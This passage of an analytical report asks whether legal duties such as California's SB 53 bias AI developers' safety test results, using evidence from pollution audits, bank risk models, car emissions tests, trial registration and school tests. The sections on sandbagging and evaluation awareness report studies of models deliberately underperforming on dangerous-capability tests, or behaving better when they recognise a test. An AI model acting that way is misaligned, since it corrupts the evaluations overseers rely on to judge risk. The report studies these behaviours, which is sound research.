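The share of readings that auditors reported as compliant fell by 15 percentage points under the new system, so judging by the audit reports alone, the plants looked dirtier even as they became cleaner. By the formula influence = ΔR − ΔP, the new system's influence was about +0.21 standard deviations, because auditors' readings rose by that much relative to the repeat readings. (Pollution later fell by the same amount, but this is a coincidence.) Influence can therefore make results more accurate if the earlier results were biased. If AI developers' reported scores make their models look more dangerous after a commitment, one possible reason is more honest testing.

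### Which part of the new system worked

The experiment tested the new system as a package, and the sample was too small to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would win business, even with occasional checks. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra money without doing better audits. If a lottery assigned the auditors but plants could still bargain over the fee, the fee might not cover the cost of taking any measurements.

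The evidence on individual parts of the new system is weaker. Auditors in the new system reported higher pollution from the start, before their pay depended on accuracy. When the accuracy bonus began, their readings rose a further 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group. This suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, and something else could have changed at the start of the second year. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors whose work at one control plant had recently been checked reported more accurately at other control plants.

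Some auditors did good work even under the old system. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) suggests that these auditors stayed in business by using their reputation to protect selected clients from the regulator. Their clients incurred fewer costly penalties, and the better auditors seem to have earned more, though that estimate is imprecise. A developer might similarly pay extra for a respected evaluator, but only for models it expects to do well. Good evaluators could then make a living without making the average result more reliable.

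Gujarat later adopted much of the new system. According to 3ie (2019), which funded the research, the regulator's leadership approved random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks by academic auditors in 2012, and the board introduced them in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes software that assigns the auditors, so neither officials nor auditors can choose who audits which plant. Industry pays the fixed fee, so a regulator can run such a system without a research budget. Because the reform was statewide, there is no randomised control group to show whether the gains lasted. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the gains might fade, for example if the people doing the rechecks began colluding with the auditors.

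### What carries over to AI testing

A developer that tests its own model has at least as strong a conflict of interest as a plant that hires its auditor. The Gujarat results also suggest caution about reforms that regulate auditors but let clients choose them, as Illinois's law and the proposed FRONTIER Act do. Gujarat's old rules threatened bad auditors with decertification, but 29 percent of readings were still false. The threat might work better in AI, where a few well-known evaluators would have more reputation to lose, but that also depends on how much developers now rely on outside evaluators and on what terms.

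The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over to AI. In Gujarat, the state set the pollution limits, and two competent teams could measure the same chemical in the same way. Under SB 53, an AI developer sets its own threshold, and two honest teams can get different scores because one is better at drawing out the model's abilities. Retesting is easier for AI, though, because a developer can save a fixed copy of a model (a snapshot), while a plant's emissions vary from day to day.

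Plants cut pollution where they expected the regulator to impose severe penalties. SB 53's fines are small for the largest developers, so more accurate AI testing might produce truer reports without making models safer.

### When a high score brings a penalty

An AI model can also lower its own score by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. Early experiments mostly showed that models can do this. In *AI Sandbagging* (2025), van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues got models including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do worse on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping up their scores on tests of harmless ones. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) measured how closely models could hit a target score set by the testers. In both cases the models were following instructions, so the results matter mainly because a dishonest developer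 could give such instructions too.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on AI scheming, describes an experiment that came closer to showing whether a model underperforms because of the consequences of a high score. Testers told a model that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. The model did worse than it did without that warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. However, the testers had also given it the goal of advancing mathematical research, so they had supplied a reason for it to seek deployment.

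In *Propensities Please* (2026), a model sandbagged on 43 percent of questions when testers told it that they would treat high scores as a sign of danger. After further training taught the model that high scores really would bring a penalty, it sandbagged on 96 percent. The researchers designed the test to give the model a strong reason to underperform, so neither figure estimates how often models sandbag in ordinary safety testing. The 53-point rise measures the effect of the training. To measure the effect of the warning, one would subtract the sandbagging rate on the same questions without the warning from the 43 percent.

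The rise still suggests that a law could lower scores without anyone at the developer intending it. Developers collect much of their training data from the public web, where people write about laws such as SB 53. A model could learn from this material that a high score leads to restrictions. It is unknown whether ordinary news and commentary would have an effect comparable to that of targeted training.

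### Evaluation awareness and its measured effects

Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls harder on the day of the visit. A model that recognises a test can likewise behave better than it would in real use. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a survey of research on AI deception, cites a 2025 finding by Fan and colleagues that models behave more safely when they recognise an evaluation, and that the effect grows with scale.

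Newer results are more mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tests models on hazardous tasks in single exchanges and in continuous control of a simulated robot. Where the model's reasoning was visible, it showed signs that the model suspected a test in 19 percent of the single exchanges and 6 percent of the robot-control episodes. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes with such signs and 39 percent of those without. The other two open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when these signs were present.

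Suppose that the suspicion caused the whole 15-point gap. A model that suspected a test 19 percent of the time would then have a measured rate of unsafe actions about 3 points too low:

0.19 × 15 ≈ 2.9

If the model recognised every test, the error would be the full 15 points. Recognising the test may not cause the gap, though, because a blatantly dangerous task could make a model both more suspicious and more careful. *SayDo* found that recognition had no systematic influence on outcomes overall. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation where refusing might be the correct answer, but then carried out the hazardous instruction.

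These rates also depend on being able to read the model's reasoning. The summaries of Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning contained no sign of evaluation awareness, and the GPT models' reasoning was visible too rarely to support a firm conclusion. A model can recognise a test without writing that down, so a low rate is only weak evidence that it can't recognise one.

An overall rate of awareness may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examined open models in six ways and found only weak links between the measures, which included whether a model's behaviour shows that it has detected a test, whether its internal activity represents one, and how far safety-related wording changes its answers. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) adds that the effect depends on what kind of test the model thinks it is taking. A model that thinks its capabilities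 are being tested is more likely to comply with the request, which could make it look more dangerous. Evaluation awareness can therefore bias a result in either direction.

None of these studies compares legally required tests with other tests. They show that a model's behaviour can differ when it recognises a test, but not that commitments make models better at recognising tests. To establish that, researchers would need to give the same model both kinds of test and see whether it recognised the legally required ones more often.

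### An experiment that would come closer

A regulator could adapt the Gujarat design by keeping a list of qualified evaluators and holding a lottery for each model and type of risk. The lottery would decide whether the developer chooses the evaluator or the regulator assigns one at random. A common fund would pay the assigned evaluators, and a separate team would repeat a random sample of tests from both groups on the same model snapshots. Splitting the tests within each model would avoid comparing one company with another.

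An experiment that assigns evaluators to developers might be feasible even though there are few frontier developers. If assignment reduced false results from 29 to 5 percent, as in Gujarat, about 35 independent results in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting a drop from 29 to 19 percent would take about 280 per group. The real numbers would be higher, because results from the same developer are not fully independent.

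This would still test only the evaluator's incentives. To test the commitment itself, a regulator could randomly choose, before testing begins, which of a developer's results will trigger legal duties and which will only be recorded. An outside team could then retest the same snapshots and compare the gap between its scores and the developer's across the two groups. Testers could also randomise what they tell the model about the consequences, to separate the model's response from the developer's. A regulator could hardly waive safeguards for a dangerous model to run an experiment, but it could randomise only lesser duties, such as extra reporting.

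## Before-and-after evidence from banks, cars, medical trials and schools

No regulator appears to have run such an experiment on AI testing. In other fields, governments have attached penalties, rewards or disclosure duties to figures that companies, researchers and schools report about their own work, and studies have examined how those figures changed. These studies are weaker than the Gujarat experiment because many other things can change in the same year that a rule does. They are most useful where the reported figures can be checked against independent evidence, such as loan defaults, cars' measured fuel use or pupils' results on a second test.

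### German banks and the risk of default

A bank has to fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. Under Basel I, a 1988 international agreement, the capital a bank needed for a company loan did not depend on how risky the company was. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use their own statistical models to estimate the probability that a borrower will default within a year. A lower estimate means a lower capital requirement. An AI developer under SB 53 is in a similar position when its own test score determines whether it has to pay for extra safeguards.

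Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the German central bank's register of large loans from 2008 to 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample adopted the new model-based approach, but they made about half of the loans. Supervisors had to approve the model for each group of loans, so moving all of a bank's loans to the new approach could take five years. In the meantime, these banks reported default estimates for all their loans, but only some of the estimates affected how much capital they needed.

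When the estimate affected their capital requirements, the banks predicted on average that 1.8 percent of loans would default within a year, but 2.6 percent did. When it didn't, they predicted 2.6 percent, and 2.2 percent defaulted.

The two groups of loans went to different borrowers, which might explain the contrast. Behn and colleagues therefore compared estimates for companies that borrowed from two of these banks in the same year, when one bank's estimate affected its capital and the other's did not. A company that defaults on one loan generally counts as defaulting on all of them, so both banks were estimating the same probability of default, and ΔP is zero in the formula influence = ΔR − ΔP. The estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 percent lower than the others. Unless the two banks' models differed for some unrelated reason, the whole gap is influence.

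Banks underestimated defaults most where low estimates saved them the most capital. A small cut in the estimated default rate saves much more capital for the safest borrowers than for riskier ones. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks predicted that 0.06 percent would default, and 0.53 percent did, almost nine times as many. In the quarter with the highest estimates, actual defaults were only 1.2 times the prediction. Banks that were short of capital also gave lower estimates for the same company than banks with plenty. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, 76 percent more than they had to hold against the unsecured part of these loans.

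Banks seem to have done this in new lending rather than by revising old estimates. When an existing loan moved to the new approach, its estimate did not change significantly, perhaps because supervisors would have noticed a sudden drop. But estimates fell short by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and 1 point more in 2010, for loans made in the 12 months after the reform than for loans made in the 12 months before. Loans still under the old approach showed no such difference. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have left unfavourable information out of the parts of a model that rely on judgement, such as the quality of a company's management.

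Competition could also explain why the risk estimates on new loans were too low, even if every bank reported honestly. When several banks compete for a borrower, the one whose model rates the borrower safest will tend to win. Behn and colleagues can't exclude this, but they point out that banks charged the same company more interest on loans under the new approach, which is odd if the banks believed the company was safer. (The researchers had to infer the interest rates, and could do so for only a small part of the sample.) The financial crisis is a less convincing explanation, because the banks' other loans went through the same crisis without a similar error.

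The models used to set capital requirements were slightly better than the others at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who wouldn't, but they underestimated the overall level of risk. An AI developer's tests could have the same fault, ranking its models correctly from least to most dangerous while placing all of them too far below the threshold.

### Carbon dioxide in the laboratory and on the road

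The European Commission announced in 2007 that it would limit the carbon dioxide emissions of new cars. The limit became law in 2009 and applied in full from 2015. The new cars each manufacturer sold had to average no more than 130 grams per kilometre, adjusted for their weight. A manufacturer that stayed at 146 grams, the 2007 average, would have owed fines of about €1,280 per car.

The official figures came from a laboratory test in which a car followed a fixed driving pattern on rollers. Manufacturers could prepare a single car for the test with tape, special tyres and software that ran the engine differently during it. Reynaert (2020), in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, found that average official emissions fell by 14 percent between 2007 and 2011, although cars became slightly heavier, larger and more powerful. He compared the official figures with actual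 emissions, estimated from drivers' fuel purchases and odometer readings.

For cars with both measures, adjusting for size and power, official emissions fell 2.6 percentage points a year faster after the announcement than before it, while actual emissions fell only 0.8 points a year faster. With ΔR at −2.6 and ΔP at −0.8, influence is −1.8 points a year, so about 70 percent of the extra improvement appeared only in laboratory tests. The EU had aimed to cut emissions by 18 percent. In Reynaert's simulation of the rule, which uses this 70 percent figure, the actual cut is 5 percent.

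The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has followed the same gap over a longer period. In its 2018 update, Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019), in *From Laboratory to Road*, combined data on about 1.3 million cars from eight countries. Actual emissions were 8 percent above the official figure in 2001 and 39 percent above it in 2017. Over the same years, the official average fell from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre. Applying each gap to the official average gives a rough figure for the road:

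2001: 170 × 1.08 ≈ 184 grams
2017: 119 × 1.39 ≈ 165 grams

Official emissions therefore fell by 30 percent and actual emissions by about 10 percent. These estimates are not exact. The ICCT's *From laboratory to road* series put the gap for 2016 at 42 percent in its 2017 edition. The 2018 update put the gap for 2017 at 39 percent and found almost no change from 2016, implying a lower figure for 2016 than the earlier edition gave.

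Many of the drivers volunteered their fuel records, and people who log their fuel use may not drive like everyone else. Tietge and colleagues argue that this bias should be roughly constant over time, so it would affect the size of the gap but not its growth. An earlier update in the series also found that the gap jumped when manufacturers redesigned a model, which suggests that the increase came from the cars rather than the drivers.

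It is harder to show that the EU limit caused the growth, because the gap was already widening before 2007, when manufacturers had only voluntary targets. After 2007, many European countries also began to tax cars according to their official emissions, so Reynaert can't attribute the whole fall in official emissions to the EU limit. Because the taxes also tied money to the laboratory result, the studies are still evidence that financial consequences distort a measure, but they are weaker evidence that the EU limit itself did.

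A 2012 ICCT report found that the gap grew faster after 2007, two years before the limit became law. By 2011, most manufacturers had met a target that would not fully apply until 2015. This is an anticipation effect, in which people change their behaviour before a commitment takes effect because they expect it. Anyone who treated 2015 as the starting date would count many distorted figures as "before" results and underestimate the rule's influence.

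Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, estimate that carmakers passed on, through lower prices, enough of the savings from gaming the test to leave buyers better off overall, even those misled by the ratings. Everyone else bore the climate damage. An AI developer's customers might similarly gain from cheaper or earlier access to a model whose test results understate a catastrophic risk, so regulators shouldn't count on customers to object.

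### The Volkswagen road test

Volkswagen's fraud involved nitrogen oxides, which damage health, not carbon dioxide. In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure emissions from three diesel cars on American roads, in a study commissioned by the ICCT. Both Volkswagens met the legal limit in the laboratory, but on the road one emitted roughly 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which suggested that ordinary driving conditions did not cause the excess emissions.

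In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised the official test and ran the full emissions controls only then. Outside engineers had exposed the problem without access to the software, and without looking for fraud, by measuring the same pollutant on the road, where the software did not detect a test. An AI model that behaves well only when it recognises an evaluation would produce the same pattern, though a model might learn this behaviour without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers programmed it deliberately.

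### Heart trials before and after registration

A medical trial can measure many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and the width of an artery. If researchers choose the main outcome after the trial, they can pick one that makes the treatment look effective. In 1997, a US law created a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, where researchers have to name their main outcome in advance. The law set no target for how many treatments should work.

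*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all with funding from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). The 30 trials published before 2000 were all unregistered, and 17 of them (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. The 25 trials published from 2000 onwards were all registered, and only 2 (8 percent) found a benefit.

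Nobody has an independent record of how well each treatment really worked, so the trials have no equivalent of the default rate or the road test. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the researchers reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If they had been free to make one of these measures the main outcome after seeing the data, they could have claimed success in about half of the later trials, close to the share before 2000.

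Chance alone could produce that many. At the usual 5 percent significance level, a treatment that does nothing has a 2.5 percent chance of appearing beneficial on any one outcome. With 25 unrelated outcomes, the chance that it appears beneficial on at least one is

1 − 0.975²⁵ ≈ 47 percent

The outcomes in a real trial are related, so a trial would need more of them to reach this figure. The principle is the same as reporting the lowest of five test runs.

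However, every trial published before 2000 was unregistered and every later one was registered, so the data can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around that time. Ordinary heart care improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and NHLBI became more closely involved in designing and running the trials. The earlier trials included beta blockers for heart attack patients and drugs to lower blood pressure, while the later ones included vitamin E, omega-3 fatty acids and hormone therapy, so the later group may have contained fewer treatments that work.

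The later trials may also have used tougher comparisons. Kaplan and Irvin found that placebo use had hardly changed, from 60 percent of the earlier trials to 64 percent of the later ones, but a count of placebos doesn't show everything a control group received. In AIM-HIGH, a later trial that tested niacin and found no benefit, the control group also received some niacin. *Niacin Alternatives for Dyslipidemia* argues that this left the trial with little chance of detecting a benefit.

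Registration also came late for many of these trials. According to the start dates that Kaplan and Irvin list, 18 of the 25 registered trials had begun before 2000. Their researchers registered them before publication, but not necessarily before the work began. Registration therefore constrained the researchers less than the phrase "declared in advance" suggests, though they may not have seen the results when they registered.

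Large trials often find no benefit anyway. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reports that only 33 of 120 very large trials significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome. In fertility medicine, *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* found that the share of trials without a significant result rose from 60 percent in 2010–2015 to 75 percent in 2021–2025, long after Kaplan and Irvin's dividing line. That comparison rests on only 35 trials, five of them in the earliest period, but it shows that a rise in null results can have other causes.

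Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't show that registration caused the change. Registration probably contributed, since 12 trials showed a benefit on some other measure, but the fall from 57 to 8 percent likely overstates its effect.

### School tests in Kentucky and Texas

In the early 1990s, Kentucky introduced a state test with cash rewards for schools whose scores rose enough and sanctions for schools whose scores fell. A sample of the state's pupils also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test with no consequences for their schools. If pupils had really learned more, scores should have risen on both tests.

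*The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Koretz and Barron, 1998) found that fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation in two years on the state test but did not rise at all on the national test. Mathematics scores rose on both tests, but by roughly four times as much on the state test. If the national test gives the true improvement, the whole state-test gain in reading and about three quarters of the gain in mathematics were spurious.

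Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) made the same comparison in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* and found that gains on the state's high-stakes test were generally several times as large as those on the national test. The gap between white and minority pupils also shrank quickly on the state test but not on the national one. Officials who relied on the state test would therefore have misjudged both the average gains and whether minority pupils were catching up.

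The main objection is that the two tests don't cover the same material. Teachers who concentrate on what the state wants pupils to learn may raise scores on the state test without helping much on the national one, and that is not necessarily a distortion. The objection is weaker in Kentucky, because the state based its test partly on the national test's content. Scores on a new test also tend to rise in the first few years as teachers and pupils get used to it, even without rewards. Neither state had comparison schools that took the state test without the consequences.

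### Comparing the rules

| Field | What the rule did | Change in what people reported | Independent measure | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German banks, from 2007 | Let a bank's own risk estimate set its capital requirement | Estimates 22–29% lower for the same company | Defaults exceeded the estimates | The most optimistic bank wins the loan |
| EU cars, announced 2007 | Fined manufacturers with high official emissions | Official emissions fell 30%, 2001–2017 | Road emissions fell about 10% | National taxes; the gap was already growing |
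| US heart trials, from 2000 | Had researchers name the main outcome in advance | Trials finding a benefit fell from 57% to 8% | None | Different treatments and better ordinary care |
| Kentucky schools, early 1990s | Rewarded or punished schools according to scores | Reading scores up about 0.75 standard deviations | No gain on the national test | The tests cover different material |

These cases broadly fit the distinction between rules that bind the method and rules that bind the result. Trial registration bound the method, and researchers seem to have reported results more honestly afterward. The other rules gave people a reason to want a particular result, and the reported figures became less accurate. But trial registration is also the only case without an independent measure of the truth, so the evidence that it improved reporting is weaker than the evidence that reporting got worse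 under the other rules.

The rules for banks and cars also specified how to measure, at least formally. German banks had to show that they had already used each model internally for three years, and had to validate it every year after approval. The EU prescribed the laboratory test for cars. Neither requirement kept the figures accurate once they had financial consequences. Supervisors checked models one at a time, which made a small bias across many loans hard to detect, and manufacturers were free to prepare the vehicle for the car test.

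Tightening the method may help only for a while. The EU began replacing its old laboratory test with a more demanding one in 2017. Under the old test, Tietge and colleagues had found a 39 percent gap between actual and advertised emissions across Europe. According to e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*, a later ICCT study put the gap for cars registered in Germany at 8 percent in 2018 and 14 percent in 2022. The new test seems to have removed most of the distortion at first, but manufacturers still had the same reason to look for weaknesses in it.

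Registration may have worked better because heart researchers can't easily change a drug to suit the outcome they have registered. A car manufacturer can redesign the car around the test, and a school can redesign its lessons. An AI developer can similarly retrain its model. If developers had to register their tests in advance, they would find it harder to pick the most flattering result, but they could still tune the model to those tests.

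Rules about results also partly worked. Reynaert estimates that 30 percent of the extra improvement in cars was real. In Texas, fourth-grade mathematics scores on the national test rose faster than in the country as a whole. Progress can be real even when the reported figure has been influenced, and a regulator might accept some influence if the progress is large enough and the regulator knows how far to discount the figure.

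Accuracy depends on who controls the measurement as well as on what the rule binds. In Gujarat, the legal limits stayed the same, but readings became far more accurate once plants no longer chose and paid their auditors. The banks, manufacturers and schools all had a large part in producing the figures that determined how they were treated.

Researchers tend to study measures they already suspect, so published cases probably overstate how much influence is usual. The 70 percent for cars and the 75 percent for mathematics in Kentucky are therefore not a reliable guide to its typical size. These cases do show that most of a reported improvement can be an artefact, and that this can go on for years under active supervision.

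### Where AI differs

Behn and colleagues had almost 300,000 loan records from 45 banks, and Tietge and colleagues had data on over a million cars. Samples that large let them detect a modest bias and check whether it was worst where the incentive was strongest. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and each releases a handful of major models a year, so the industry average could move if one company changes its testing methods or its head of safety. AI researchers could hope for a sample closer to Kaplan and Irvin's 55 trials, which were too few to rule out the rival explanations.

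AI models also change much faster than the other products. The EU kept its old car test unchanged from the 1990s until the replacement began in 2017, so researchers could follow one measure for well over a decade. A dangerous-capability test may stop being informative within a year or two, once most new models score near the top. The developer then moves to a harder test, so there may be no common measure from before and after a commitment took effect.

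The greatest obstacle is probably the lack of an agreed true outcome to check evaluations against. Banks learn within a year whether a borrower has defaulted, and fuel use is becoming easier to check. The Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *New analysis shows real-world fuel economy ‘gap’ stabilising* describes EU rules that require manufacturers to disclose data from on-board fuel meters for all new cars from 2021. AI developers can monitor how customers use their models, but the catastrophes that SB 53 is meant to prevent should be extremely rare, so a year without one is weak evidence that the reported risk was accurate.

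The safest quarter of the German loans contained about 59,000 loan records. At the banks' estimated default rate of 0.06 percent, about 36 of them should have defaulted. The actual rate was 0.53 percent, or about 315 defaults, a difference too large to attribute to luck. The same error would be much harder to detect with only ten AI models. If developers reported a 0.06 percent yearly chance of catastrophe for each model and the true chance was 0.53 percent, there would still be a 95 percent chance of no catastrophe in a given year, compared with over 99 percent if the reports were right.

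## What surveys of published AI evaluations show

Researchers have mostly studied what AI developers publish, because there are few frontier models and no yearly count of catastrophes to check test results against. They have counted the evaluations in system cards, scored safety frameworks, and traced what companies do when outsiders report a problem. Unlike the evidence from banks and cars, this evidence is about AI itself, but nearly all of it measures what developers disclose or promise rather than whether their reported scores are correct.

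No published study appears to compare developers' evaluation results from before and after the EU's Code of Practice (July 2025), the start of SB 53 (January 2026) or the start of EU enforcement (August 2026). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) and *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compare developers that signed the EU code with those that didn't, but they score transparency. Mojica-Hanke (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, found that references to the AI Act were rare on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The references on model pages were mainly claims of compliance or statements that passed responsibility to users.

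### Framework revisions before and after SB 53

A study of safety frameworks comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and broke them down into individual commitments. For each pair of consecutive versions, Zhu identified which commitments had changed and then read the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. A change counts as silent if the account would not tell a reader that this commitment had changed and in which direction:

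silent share = (changes not mentioned + changes mentioned only vaguely) / all material changes

Eight of the revisions that Zhu traced came with an account of the changes. Of the 392 material changes in those eight revisions, 252 (64 percent) were silent, including 118 that the accounts did not mention at all. The table splits these revisions at 1 January 2026, when SB 53 began to require a published justification for material changes.

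| Developer | Silent share, revision before 2026 | Silent share, revision in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 56% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 48% |
| OpenAI | 57% | – |
| Meta | – | 67% |
| Microsoft | – | 86% |
| Naver | – | 71% |
| All changes | 60% | 67% |

The overall rise comes mostly from differences in which companies revised their frameworks in each period. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both periods. Their combined share rose only from 61 to 63 percent, as one company's share rose and the other's fell. Zhu makes no causal claim from so few revisions, and the figures provide no evidence that SB 53 made framework changes easier to follow.

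Changes to a framework affect how test results are judged, because the framework sets which scores count as dangerous. Across the twelve pairs of versions that Zhu traced, 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Revisions often removed a number from commitments about thresholds. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research once gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, but a later version refers only to "historical rates". A developer with a vaguer threshold can more easily decide that the same score falls below it.

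This loosening began before SB 53. Across the same twelve pairs, changes of this kind made up 78 percent of the changes to existing commitments before 2026 and 72 percent afterwards. The earliest of these revisions, Anthropic's, dates from October 2024, before the bill existed, though companies may have loosened some commitments in anticipation of the law.

Zhu used versions of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, for much of the coding, and no second person coded the changes independently. Anthropic is also one of the companies studied. Claude's coding mostly matched Zhu's on which changes were material. It matched less well on whether a company had announced a change clearly or only vaguely, and the 64 percent figure depends on that distinction. Zhu also left out system cards, so the study can't show whether the results themselves changed.

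SB 53 may have required little that was new. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Bloomberg Law that the companies covered by the law were "basically already doing these things" (*AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law*, 2025). If so, comparing documents from before and after the law would show little change, even if the new penalties had altered how companies test.

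The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a cruder comparison. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to June 2026. Of the eight companies also graded in the winter 2025 edition, one had a higher overall grade, four had a lower one and three were unchanged. Two of the four whose grades fell, Z.ai and DeepSeek, are Chinese, so American and European law is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The new edition also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, which could have lowered grades by themselves.

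The reviewers found that five American developers published or updated fuller frameworks as US and EU deadlines approached, but four of them also weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development. The institute's grades reflect its view of good policy as well as the quality of companies' tests. It campaigns for tighter control of AI, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised.

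### What companies do about outside findings

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Stephen Casper and three co-authors asked whether companies act on the risks that outsiders find. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings in them.

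Most of these findings contained nothing specific for a company to fix. The researchers classed 211 as adverse, meaning that each rested on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described a possible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86 percent), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding.

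A company can fix a problem without meeting that definition. It may repair a safeguard quietly because a public description would help attackers, or include the fix in a larger update without crediting the evaluator. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, they would have acted on 102 of the 179 findings, or 57 percent, instead of the 14 percent in the public record. Nobody outside the companies knows the real figure. The public figure can also be too high, since a company can announce a fix that doesn't work.

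Governments responded slightly more often by this count. The researchers documented some influence on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19 percent), but only one case involved binding action. Most of the study period was before SB 53 took effect, and all but the last month was before EU enforcement began, so the low figure is weak evidence of how regulators will use their new powers.

The study measures how companies respond to results, so its figures don't show whether those results were correct. A false alarm that a company rightly ignored would count among the 154 adverse findings. The count would leave out any evaluation that wrongly reported a model was safe, because that finding isn't adverse. This is the error to expect when a developer wants a low score, so the study can't detect the influence that matters most here.

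If developers can usually leave an adverse outside finding unanswered, they have less at stake and less reason to influence it. That could change if regulators begin to treat such findings as evidence that a company broke its own framework. Later findings would then matter more to developers, who might become more careful about which outsiders they give access to.

### Scorecards for the voluntary pledges

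Earlier scorecards covered pledges without penalties, so they are mainly useful as history. In 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House, among other things, to test their models internally and externally before release and to report what they found. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their public record in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The average company earned just over half the available points, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent.

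The Seoul commitments of May 2024 gave companies until February 2025 to publish frameworks. The Midas Project (2025), a group that campaigns for companies to keep such promises, found that ten of the sixteen signatories had not publicly met every part of the pledge by the deadline. It gave six companies an F and Anthropic the highest grade, a B-.

By the end of 2025, twelve companies had frontier safety frameworks, but most had promised little in them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored each framework against 65 criteria and found a median score of 18 percent. A framework combining the best commitment any company had made on each criterion would have scored 54 percent. SB 53 therefore made few demanding commitments enforceable in January 2026, and a developer with a weak framework could comply with it without changing its tests.

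These scorecards give companies credit for what they say in public, so a company that published a detailed account of an easy test could outscore one that tested thoroughly and published nothing. Higher scores after a commitment would be evidence that companies were disclosing more, as the theory of unravelling predicts when regulators punish false statements. Readers could not tell from the scores whether the disclosed results were accurate.

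### Before and after safeguards

Some comparisons labelled "before and after" refer to the addition of safeguards. A pre-mitigation evaluation tests what a model can do before the developer adds refusals and filters, and a post-mitigation evaluation tests it afterwards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research group FAR.AI, argues that companies should report both. At the time, OpenAI did so for its o1 model. Anthropic reported only pre-mitigation results for Claude 3.5, Google reported only post-mitigation results for Gemini 1.5, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1.

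Bowen and colleagues had no access to the unprotected models, so they estimated the models' dangerous knowledge by asking chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests from someone trying to build a chemical weapon and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
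|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 knew about equally much, but GPT-4o was far more willing to help. Reporting only the knowledge score would have made the two models look equally dangerous, and reporting only the willingness score would have made o1 look similar to the less knowledgeable Gemini. All four models are now old, and the study was a demonstration of the method, so its results are not evidence about current systems.

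The distinction matters for any comparison of results from before and after a commitment. If a developer published the first kind of score for o1 in one year and the second kind in the next, the headline figure would fall by more than 55 points even though the model had not changed. The second report could be accurate in every detail, but a reader who treated both figures as "the chemical weapons result" would mistake a change in reporting for an improvement in safety.

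### China's registration tests

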